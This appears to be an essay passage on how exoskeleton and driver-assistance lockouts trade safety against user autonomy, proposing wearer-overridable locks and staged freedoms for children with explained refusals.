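A lockout also affects some users more than others. A driver locked out of Autopilot can still drive. IIHS describes partial automation as a convenience because its research on BMW and Nissan cars found no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic braking. But someone locked out of an exoskeleton may have no other way to walk.

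A restriction can last for years. Americans waited eight years longer than Europeans to use the ReWalk's stair function. Whether the delay was worth it depends partly on how many accidents it prevented, which nobody knows, and on how much American users would have valued the function.

The case for restriction is stronger for children. Borenstein and colleagues note that children have little experience of such devices and may not recognise their dangers, while teenagers are often drawn to risk. But children differ in age, experience and health, and the researchers do not settle how much freedom each should have.

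Children without exoskeletons climb trees and sometimes fall. In a 2024 statement on outdoor play, the Canadian Paediatric Society distinguishes risks, which a child can recognise and decide how to handle, from hazards, which she cannot. A child wearing an exoskeleton can see that a climbing frame is high, but not that the battery is nearly flat or that the motors cannot hold her on a ladder. This suggests that the device should protect her from its hidden limits and leave more of the visible risks to her and her parents.

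For adults, a lock that the wearer can override would protect people who misunderstand the device without stopping everyone else. Before unlocking stair climbing, a wearer might have to practise on a short flight in the clinic, secured by a harness, and describe what happens if the power fails. She could then decide for herself whether to unlock it. A few locks should have no override, such as one that prevents a climb when the battery cannot last to the top, because the device would be unable to do what she wants.

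Children who use an exoskeleton could get more freedom in stages. A therapist, the parents and the child could agree which places and activities to allow, and review the list as she grows and her skills improve. The exoskeleton should explain each refusal in words she understands, so that she learns the limit instead of just looking for a way round it. A record of the refusals could also help her parents and therapist. If the exoskeleton refused to climb the same step at school every morning, for example, they could ask the school for a ramp.
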